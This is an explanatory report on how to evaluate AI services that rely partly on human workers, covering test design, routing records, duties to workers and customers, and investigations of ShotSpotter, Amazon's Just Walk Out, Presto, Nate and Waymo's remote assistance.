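An average can also hide who depends on the workers. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three methods for deciding which chest X-rays to pass to people. The rarer of the two image classes made up about 3% of the training data. When the systems passed on about 10% of all images, they passed on between 38% and 48% of the rare ones. If a vendor with such a system removed its workers, patients with the rare result would suffer most, but the overall score might hardly change. Palomba and colleagues found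 that passing X-ray cases to people clearly improved accuracy for male patients, while the improvement for female patients was smaller and could have been due to chance. An evaluator should therefore report results separately for each important type of job and group of people.

### Why a second test may give a different result

A hybrid service's test scores may depend on who is working. It may have its most experienced workers on Monday and three new recruits on Sunday, whereas a tester can expect a fixed version of a program to score similarly on both days. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) represents a person's accuracy as a curve that rises with practice and then falls with fatigue. Under that assumption, a worker's accuracy needs to be estimated separately for the 20th and 300th invoices of the day.

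The mix of jobs can matter as much as the number of jobs. Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxies each as smooth or not smooth. When smooth galaxies made up 90% of the images, people classified 62% of them correctly, compared with 72% when the two kinds were equally common and 79% when smooth galaxies made up 10%. The researchers' tentative explanation is that long runs of the same answer made people doubt their judgment.

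The participants were online recruits who got no feedback, so trained workers might be less affected. But if the effect also occurs at work, a vendor that adjusts its AI to pass a different mix of jobs to its workers will also change their accuracy, so the evaluator can't keep using the old figure of 97%.

Repeating a test on the same jobs doesn't solve the problem, because different workers may handle them the second time. *CrowdHub* (2019) reports that the time per decision fell from 24 seconds to 14 between two runs of the same online task, both limited to new workers. By contrast, *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) found that individual online workers' accuracy changed very little over long periods. These findings suggest that an evaluator should worry more about who is working than about whether each person has changed since the last test. If the same workers get the jobs again,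 they may remember them.

Differences between workers also make a test less precise than its size suggests. Suppose eight workers process 50 test invoices each, 400 in total, and their average accuracy is 94%. If they were all equally accurate, the margin of error would be about 2.3 points. If their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points, the margin is about 4.1 points, because the evaluator has sampled only eight people. Spreading the invoices over several weeks and shifts reduces this error more than sending another 400 on the same afternoon.

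Workers may also recognise a test. Companies that hire people for small online tasks often check their work with a few questions to which the company already knows the answers. In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020) built a browser plug-in that let workers share coded fingerprints of the questions they saw. Because the set of test questions was small, questions that kept reappearing were probably tests. Workers who used the plug-in spent more time on the suspected tests, though they didn't neglect the other questions. An evaluator whose test jobs get this extra care will probably overestimate the service's ordinary accuracy.

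A version number is not enough to identify what the evaluator tested, because the vendor can keep the model unchanged while half its workers leave or the same workers get new instructions. The report should also state the dates and shifts of the test, the version of the instructions, the number of workers, and the score below which the AI handed jobs to them.

### What records an evaluator needs

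The most useful document is the routing record, which shows what happened to each job. For every invoice, it should list the arrival and delivery times, the AI's answer and confidence score, a code for any worker who handled it, and any changes that worker made. The evaluator can calculate h directly from these records.

It is especially important for the vendor to keep the AI's answers on the invoices it passed to people, because without them the evaluator can't tell how the AI would have done alone. Palomba and colleagues recognise that a system's owner may be reluctant to give these answers to an outside auditor.

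The EU's Digital Services Act provides a rough public model for routing records. Online platforms have to add an entry to a public database for each decision to moderate a user's content. According to *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025), the entry includes whether the platform found the content automatically and whether it made the decision automatically. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected 630 million entries from eight platforms for the second half of 2025. Even records required by law need checking, however. The same paper cites earlier studies in which Facebook, Instagram and X described heavy use of fully automated moderation in their own reports but did not record the decisions as fully automated in the database.

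A routing record can be wrong even when the vendor is honest, because workers may secretly use AI themselves. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, found that contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had been fired for doing this. Under internal guidance, reviewers were to judge the overall pattern of a person's work, with very fast completion as one warning sign, and not rely on AI-detection software. These contractors trained models instead of serving customers, but workers in a hybrid service face the same temptation, particularly if the vendor pays them by the job. If a record lists 30% of jobs as human work, a chatbot may have produced many of those answers.

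The evaluator should also ask for staffing figures, training materials, and the workers' instructions and targets. Suppose workers are instructed to examine every draft carefully but given a target of eight seconds per invoice. In interviews, they could explain which of the two they follow. They could also describe undocumented practices, such as approving everything in the last half-hour of a shift.

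### Duties to workers and customers

A test of a hybrid service is partly a study of people, who may not know they are being studied. University researchers normally need an ethics committee to approve such a study, especially if it involves deception. Asking for consent before each test job would spoil the test. As a reasonable compromise, the vendor can tell workers that some jobs over the next three months will be tests, and let anyone keep their results out of the study. An evaluator working without the vendor's consent can't arrange this, which is a good reason to send no more test jobs than necessary.

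The evaluator should also refuse to give the vendor scores for individual workers. The vendor might dismiss the five people with the lowest scores, who never agreed to take part in the study and may have scored low only because they got the hardest invoices. Even an average for the night shift can identify someone if only two people work it. If a test uncovers a mistake that could hurt a patient, the evaluator should report it immediately but leave out the worker's name. Workers should get their normal pay for test jobs.

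Interviews can put workers at greater risk. Cox gave contractors anonymity because they weren't permitted to speak to the press, and asked other potential sources to contact him from a device that didn't belong to their employer. A cooperating vendor, unlike the evaluator, can release workers from a secrecy agreement. Its contract with the evaluator should let workers speak in private, without the vendor being told who did. If the vendor doesn't cooperate, the evaluator should warn workers before the interview that they could face dismissal or a lawsuit, and store their names separately from what they say.

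Customers also have a claim to privacy. According to Cox, the ChatGPT conversations that contractors read could include sensitive personal information. An evaluator that studies real jobs exposes such material to another reader. Reading only a small sample in a secure room reduces this intrusion. For its own test jobs, the evaluator should use invented records, since it doesn't know who will read them.

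### Comparing the study designs

An evaluator can study a hybrid service in at least four ways, and the more informative ones need more help from the vendor.

| Design | Help needed from the vendor | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing patterns | None | A rough human share | Slow software can look like a person |
| Covert test jobs | None | Accuracy of the whole service | Can't separate the AI from the workers |
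| Switching review off at random | Control over routing | The AI's accuracy on all kinds of jobs | Some customers get unchecked answers |
| Audit of logs | Routing records | The human share and the accuracy of each part | Records may be wrong or incomplete |

Response times are the easiest evidence to collect on how much of the work people do. If 700 of 1,000 invoices come back within four seconds and the other 300 take between two and 20 minutes, people may be handling about 30% of them. This is more likely if the slow answers take longer at lunchtime, at weekends and on a public holiday in the country where the vendor employs its workers. But an AI agent can also take 20 minutes over a job, and requests can queue when computers are busy. A vendor could also delay the AI's answers so that all answers take equally long. Fast answers are better evidence of automation than slow ones are of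 human work, because nobody can read a ten-page contract and write a summary in three seconds, though a worker may still have checked the answer after delivery.

Covert test jobs show what a customer would get. The evaluator sends invoices with known answers through an ordinary account, so that the vendor can't give them to its best workers. It should use each invoice only once and make it look like normal business. Results on invoices that are easy for people but hard for software may indicate which did the work, but this becomes less useful as AI improves. Covert jobs are mainly useful for measuring the whole service and checking other evidence. For example, the evaluator can compare the times when it sent each invoice and got the result back with the times in the vendor's log.

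An evaluator can measure the AI most directly by switching off human review for a random selection of jobs, so that the service delivers the AI's answer even when it would normally have passed the job to a worker. Suppose the evaluator does this for 200 invoices and leaves another 200 under the usual system. If the service is 94% accurate with workers and 80% accurate without them, the expected numbers of wrong answers are 12 and 40. That is enough to establish a difference, but it also means about 28 extra mistakes for customers. This may be acceptable for invoices if someone corrects the mistakes before anyone pays, but it isn't acceptable for cancer scans. For scans, the vendor can instead record the AI's answer without delivering it and let a worker handle the scan as usual. The evaluator scores the recorded answer later.

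An evaluator may also want to hide the AI's drafts from workers to find out how much the drafts help. Switching the drafts on and off from one job to the next can bias the result. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, explain that as people get used to a tool, they may trust it too much, start to ignore it, or learn when it is reliable. A worker's answers without a draft may therefore reflect months of working with drafts.

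Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising people instead of jobs. Some workers would always have the AI's help, some would never have it, and others would start or stop on different dates. Those who stop can show whether relying on the AI has weakened their skills. In a review of 274 randomised trials of such tools, only 51 dealt with this kind of adaptation. Adaptation is less of a problem when the evaluator switches off human review, because a fixed model does not adapt. But a large experiment could still reduce the workers' load and make them more accurate on the jobs they still review.

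In an audit of logs, the evaluator randomly samples jobs handled by the AI and jobs handled by the workers, establishes the correct answers independently, and marks both sets of answers against them. It can't treat the workers' answers as correct, because that would give the workers a perfect score by definition. If the log includes the AI's answers on jobs it passed to workers, the evaluator can also calculate how accurate the service would be without them.

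If the vendor withholds those answers, a method from Palomba and colleagues can partly substitute for them. For example, an AI might send workers every invoice with a confidence score below 80. Invoices with scores of 79 and 81 are probably about equally difficult, but a worker handles one and the AI handles the other. If accuracy is 95% just below the cutoff and 85% just above it, workers are about 10 percentage points better on invoices of that difficulty. The evaluator needs to know at least how the AI ranked the jobs. The method also can't show how workers and the AI compare on invoices with a score of 20, where the AI might fail almost every time. In Palomba and colleagues' tests on real data, many estimates were inconclusive, partly because the datasets were small.

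The evaluator can check the logs against the payroll. If the logs show 3,000 reviews a day at two minutes each, the workers must have spent 100 hours a day on them. If the vendor paid for only 40 hours a day, the reviews were much shorter, or many of them never took place. When the vendor cooperates, the best plan is usually to audit the logs and submit a few covert jobs to test whether the logs are accurate.

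### When the AI needs its own score

A business that only wants correct invoices can judge the service as a whole. If 94% of the results are correct, they arrive on time, and the price is fixed, it makes little difference to the business whether a person typed them. Testing the AI alone would be misleading, since the business will never use it alone. The business still needs to know that people may read its documents, and the contract should guarantee the service's accuracy for as long as the business pays for it.

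Evaluators need to score the AI separately when a claim or decision depends on what the software can do by itself. An investor who hears that costs will fall as the AI improves should ask for its accuracy on the jobs that workers now handle. A hospital that plans to run the software on its own computers, without the vendor's workers, should ask for the same figure. An advertisement that describes the service as fully automatic requires evidence of how much of the work people do, which a score for the whole service can't provide. A researcher who compares the AI with another company's software needs to exclude the workers from both tests, or the vendor with more workers may appear to have the better model.

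A customer who depends on the service for years needs more than one measurement of the share of work done by people. A vendor that cuts this share from 30% to 15% may save nearly half its costs, while the customer pays the same price for less accurate results. The contract could require the vendor to report the share every month and to allow a new test whenever it changes by more than five percentage points.

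## What investigations of AI services with human workers have found

### How ShotSpotter divides the work

ShotSpotter, a system that alerts police to gunfire, is probably the most thoroughly investigated hybrid service. Its maker, now called SoundThinking, fixes microphones to street lights, typically 15 to 20 per square mile. When they pick up a sharp bang, software estimates its location from when the sound reached each microphone, and classifies it as gunfire or something else. An employee then listens to the recording, looks at the sound wave and decides whether to alert the police. The whole process should take less than 60 seconds.

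The company added reviewers in 2011 and presents them as a check on the software, but it has been much less open about how they decide. It argued in court for more than a year that its 19-page manual for reviewers was a trade secret, before the Associated Press described the manual in January 2023. According to the manual, reviewers should consider, for example, whether the audio pattern looked like "a sideways Christmas tree", and they could overrule the software.

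The manual became public through the case of Michael Williams, whom Chicago prosecutors charged with murder after a 2020 shooting. The software had classified the sound as a firecracker with 98% confidence, but a reviewer changed it to a gunshot. Williams spent nearly a year in jail before a judge dismissed the case for insufficient evidence. The city later offered him $500,000 to end his lawsuit, according to WTTW News' *A Chicago Man Was Charged With Murder Based on a ShotSpotter Alert*. SoundThinking replied that it had warned prosecutors that ShotSpotter isn't designed to detect shots inside a vehicle, where their theory placed the shooting.

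SoundThinking employees listen to every potential gunshot, according to the Pulitzer Center. The human share of alerts is therefore effectively 100%, so the accuracy of the alerts doesn't measure how good the software is. Sources also disagree about how often reviewers overrule the software. In 2021 the company told the Associated Press that reviewers disagreed with it 10% of the time. Max (2023), in *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method*, cites a company letter about eleven months in Chicago and concludes that reviewers rejected 648,332 of 691,392 gunfire classifications, or 94%. Max works for the public defender's office in Chicago's Cook County, so he isn't a neutral source.

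Both figures could be right if the 691,392 sounds include many that the software had already labelled as fireworks, since a reviewer who dismissed those would be agreeing with the software. Even a true rejection rate of 94% wouldn't prove that the software was badly made, because a company might deliberately make it oversensitive and rely on people to remove the false alarms. An evaluator would need the software's label and the reviewer's label for each sound to work out how often they disagreed.

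### What the 97% accuracy figure counts

SoundThinking advertises 97% accuracy, based on audits it commissioned. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) reported 97.63% accuracy for 2022 and found that customers had identified only 0.36% of alerts as false. The auditors counted an error only if a police department reported it and SoundThinking's own review confirmed it, and they treated every other alert as correct.

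Suppose ShotSpotter sends 1,000 alerts and fireworks caused 300 of them. At most of those 300 scenes, officers find nothing and can't tell what made the noise, so they report only four false alarms. Counting only the reported errors would give a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, when the true rate is 30%. Customers may report very few errors in practice. According to Max, the company's response to a subpoena listed only 27 requests from Chicago to reclassify an alert in 2020, although the city was receiving almost 3,000 alerts a month around that time.

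Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022) checked whether customers who rarely report errors had inflated the result. Excluding the 10% of customers who reported least lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. But this test works only if the remaining customers report most errors. If officers everywhere usually can't recognise a false alarm, accuracy would be overstated for the remaining customers too.

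### The audits in Chicago and New York

*The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (Chicago Office of Inspector General, 2021) covers 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them, which is 9.1% of all the alerts and 10.9% of the 41,830 that had a recorded outcome.

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, published in June 2024, found that police had confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts as shootings, depending on the month. In June 2023, officers responded to 940 alerts, confirmed 122 as shootings, judged 47 unfounded (fireworks, for example), and could not tell what had happened in the other 771. The share of false alarms that month could therefore have been anywhere from 5% to 87%.

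Even 5% is about 14 times the rate in SoundThinking's commissioned audit. One month in one city can't disprove a national average, and people set off many fireworks in June. But the difference suggests that some errors known to the police never entered the company's figures.

SoundThinking (2024) objected that the New York audit "measures the wrong thing". It argued that a lack of evidence doesn't prove there was no shooting, because revolvers don't eject casings, gunmen pick casings up, and witnesses refuse to talk. It also supplied recordings of what it called obvious gunfire from incidents police couldn't confirm. This is a good argument against calling every unconfirmed alert false, but the same reasoning undermines the 97% figure, because a lack of complaints doesn't prove there was a shooting.

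SoundThinking's reply to the Chicago report, *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood*, went further and argued that an alert is itself evidence of gunfire. An evaluator can't accept this, because it assumes that the alerts are correct, which is what the evaluation is testing. VerBruggen (2025) reviewed the evidence and found relatively few proven false alerts. That is true but doesn't help SoundThinking much, since officers who find an empty street can rarely prove that a noise was a firecracker.

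New York's contract made the confusion worse. It set a 90% target for this formula:

performance = alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + shootings missed or wrongly dismissed)

False alarms count as alerts sent, so they raise ShotSpotter's score. In June 2022, ShotSpotter sent 133 alerts in Manhattan and failed to report 21 shootings, which gave it a score of 86%. If it had also sent 56 false alarms, it would have scored 90%. The New York City comptroller later declined to register an extension of the contract and pointed out in *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* that the contract gave the company an incentive to over-report.

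### What other researchers measured

Duke University's Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation* reports a planned, independent study of a pilot in Durham, North Carolina. The study started with 52 known shootings in which someone in the pilot area was wounded or killed. ShotSpotter sent alerts for 26 of them, and people called 911 about 50.

ShotSpotter covers only outdoor gunfire, so some of these misses weren't failures. The researchers attributed eight to system failure or human error. If the other 18 were all outside what ShotSpotter is meant to detect, it caught 26 of 34 eligible shootings, or 76%. It did better at detecting gunfire that neighbours didn't report, with 26% of all 282 confirmed incidents producing an alert but no 911 call. The researchers had no way to estimate false alarms, according to the longer report, the Wilson Center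 for Science and Justice's *ShotSpotter Evaluation* (2024).

| Figure | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SoundThinking's commissioned audit | Accuracy, counting only errors that customers reported and the company accepted | 97.6% |
| New York's contract | Alerts as a share of alerts plus known misses | 90% target |
| Chicago's inspector general | Alerts after which police recorded evidence of a gun crime | 9.1% |
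| New York's comptroller | Alerts that police confirmed as shootings | 8% to 20% |
| Durham evaluation | Shootings with a victim that produced an alert | 50% |

All five figures can be correct, but none gives the share of alerts that are false. Comparing alerts with 911 calls gets somewhat closer to that share, because officers have similar trouble finding evidence after either. *I Studied ShotSpotter in Chicago and Kansas City* reports that police in Kansas City were 15% more likely to classify an alert as unfounded than a 911 call. The same research found that ShotSpotter brought police to gunfire faster but didn't increase the share of cases they solved or reduce the number of victims. SoundThinking says the system's greatest use is saving lives, so the last finding probably matters more to a city than the exact rate of false alarms.

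### The missing test

A controlled test could measure false alarms directly. Testers would fire guns and set off firecrackers at recorded times and places, then check which produced alerts. Independent evaluators did this for a rival system, SECURES, in two Virginia cities. Max describes one recent live-fire study by SoundThinking, but it took place in open parking lots and playing fields on a quiet night and didn't measure false alarms. Anyone testing ShotSpotter would also have to keep the date secret from its reviewers.

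Outsiders have had little chance to investigate AI services with human workers. IPVM's *Shotspotter vs Vice On Altering Evidence Allegations* reports the complaint that ShotSpotter had not allowed independent testing of its algorithms, even when IPVM asked. It also shows why evaluators should hear the vendor's side. The news site Vice had implied that ShotSpotter moved the location of the alert in the Williams case by more than a mile, but the company's coordinates showed a change of about 23 metres.

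Researchers have also struggled to get data. The economist Jennifer Doleac explains in ABA Journal's *Should the public have access to data police acquire through private companies?* that the company's contracts gave it ownership of the gunfire data by default, which stopped police from sharing the data with researchers. Its chief executive said he didn't want other people to profit from data given away free. Terms differ between cities, so researchers have reason to read the contract before they accept a refusal. Detroit's contract said that the city owned all the data, according to Axios' *FOIA Friday* (2022), and SoundThinking's *In Chicago, ShotSpotter Public Safety Data Has Always Been Public* states that Chicago could publish its data.

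### Amazon's Just Walk Out

In shops with Amazon's Just Walk Out system, customers take what they want and leave without going to a till. Cameras and shelf sensors record what they take, and Amazon charges them afterwards. Amazon promoted the system as a product of computer vision and machine learning.

In April 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that more than 1,000 workers in India helped to run Just Walk Out, Amazon's cashierless checkout system. According to a person who had worked on the technology, people reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022, when Amazon's target was 50 per 1,000. Amazon called this inaccurate. It said the workers mainly labelled video to improve the software and checked only a small minority of shopping visits, when the software was unsure, but it didn't give a percentage.

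The dispute is partly about what counts as a review. Correcting a customer's bill before Amazon sends it is part of the service, but labelling video to train the next version isn't. If the figure of 700 in 1,000 includes both, it overstates how much the service relies on people. Amazon has the records that separate the two and could have answered the report with a number. Because it didn't, readers have only an unnamed source's figure from 2022 and Amazon's "small minority", which could mean 2% or 30%.

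Many news stories also treated the report as the reason Amazon was removing the system from its larger grocery shops, a decision it announced at the same time. Amazon said customers there preferred trolleys that showed a running total. An evaluator can't learn from either explanation how accurate the bills were, which customers probably cared about more than who had checked them.

### Presto's drive-through orders

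Presto Automation sold American restaurant chains a voice system that took orders at drive-through windows. It claimed the system could handle more than 95% of orders without human intervention. In late 2023, Bloomberg reported, based on the company's filings, that workers in places such as the Philippines helped with more than 70% of orders. By then, Presto had reworded its claim to say that *restaurant staff* didn't have to intervene.

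The new wording could be accurate and still mislead. An evaluator in the restaurant would see employees cooking while a machine talked to customers, and would record an automation rate of 95%. That might satisfy the restaurant, since its own staff were free for other work. But the figure would mislead an investor, because Presto had to pay the overseas workers for every extra order.

In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what public companies tell investors, concluded that Presto had misled them. It found that the first version of the system relied on another company's speech recognition and that Presto hadn't disclosed this. Presto had said that its later version eliminated human order-taking, but the vast majority of orders needed human help. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC imposed no fine, citing the company's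 cooperation and poor finances.

### Nate's shopping app

Nate's app offered to buy items from any online shop with one tap. The company told investors that AI completed the purchases and that people were needed only in unusual cases. In 2022 The Information reported that workers in the Philippines had entered many of the orders by hand. Its sources said the share entered by hand in 2021 ranged from 60% to 100%. Nate called the criticism of its technology baseless.

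In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the SEC sued him. They accused him of raising more than $42 million by claiming automation rates above 90% when the true rate was effectively zero. Prosecutors also alleged that he hid the rate from most employees by calling it a trade secret. These accusations are not court findings. Nate had run out of money and sold its assets in January 2023, leaving investors with almost nothing.

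Investors couldn't have learned the automation rate by trying the app, because they would have received what they ordered whether software or a contractor completed the purchase. They could have asked for Nate's routing records and checked them against its payments to contractors.

### Remote help for driverless taxis

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. When a car can't interpret a scene, such as an unusual road closure, it can send a question to a remote worker. Waymo has described this arrangement publicly and says the workers advise while the software still does the driving.

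At a US Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, acknowledged that some of these workers were in the Philippines. The company then told Senator Edward Markey that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is about one worker for every 43 cars, too few to be driving the cars by remote control.

The staffing figure is consistent with a wide range of rates at which the cars need help. If a request takes 30 seconds, 70 workers could answer up to 8,400 requests an hour, or almost three per car. If the workers were busy only 5% of the time, each car would be asking for help about once every seven hours. Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles needed remote assistance, and reported in March 2026 that none would say.

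Any such figure would need a clear definition. In 2023 Cruise, a rival that has since closed its taxi service, said that its cars received remote help 2% to 4% of the time and needed it every four to five miles. The two figures are compatible, though the first sounds much better. At an average of 12 miles an hour, a car takes 20 minutes to travel four miles, and 3% of that is 36 seconds of help. Companies should report both figures, along with how long cars wait for an answer.

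The waiting time matters most when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked some streets. Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but a surge in their requests to confirm that it was safe to cross had delayed the replies. The average waiting time in an ordinary week wouldn't have revealed this weakness.

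### How the human work came to light

| Service | Who revealed the human work | What the company disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| ShotSpotter | The company, and a court case that released the manual | That reviewers exist, but not all of their instructions |
| Just Walk Out | Journalists, citing a person who had worked on it | That people check some visits, but not how many |
| Presto | Its securities filings, then journalists and the SEC | The human share, after earlier claims of automation |
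| Nate | Journalists citing insiders, then prosecutors | Almost nothing, according to prosecutors |
| Waymo | The company, and a Senate hearing | Staff numbers and locations, but not how often cars need help |

No planned independent evaluation revealed the human work in any of these five cases. The Durham study came closest, but the researchers already knew about ShotSpotter's reviewers, and the summary of their results doesn't separate human mistakes from system failures. The public auditors in Chicago and New York described the review process using public records and information from the company. They added counts of what happened after the alerts.

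These five cases became known because someone spoke up, sued or filed a document, so they can't show how often evaluations miss human workers. But it makes sense that insiders find out sooner than evaluators. A worker who types in orders all day knows the app isn't automatic, whereas an evaluator with an ordinary account sees only a completed order.

The cases also differ in how much the companies concealed. Prosecutors describe deliberate deception at Nate, and the SEC found that Presto had misled investors. Waymo and SoundThinking present their workers as a safeguard, which is a reasonable use of people when a mistake could injure someone. However, both companies have left out figures that would help outsiders judge how well the software itself works.

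Government action against Presto and Nate relied on laws that protect investors. A restaurant or hospital that buys a hybrid service can't count on the same scrutiny, particularly if the vendor is privately owned and publishes no accounts. Before signing a contract, the buyer can at least look for evidence of human workers, starting with the vendor's job advertisements. Max found SoundThinking's advertisement for reviewers, which asked for a year's professional experience, "preferably in a call center".
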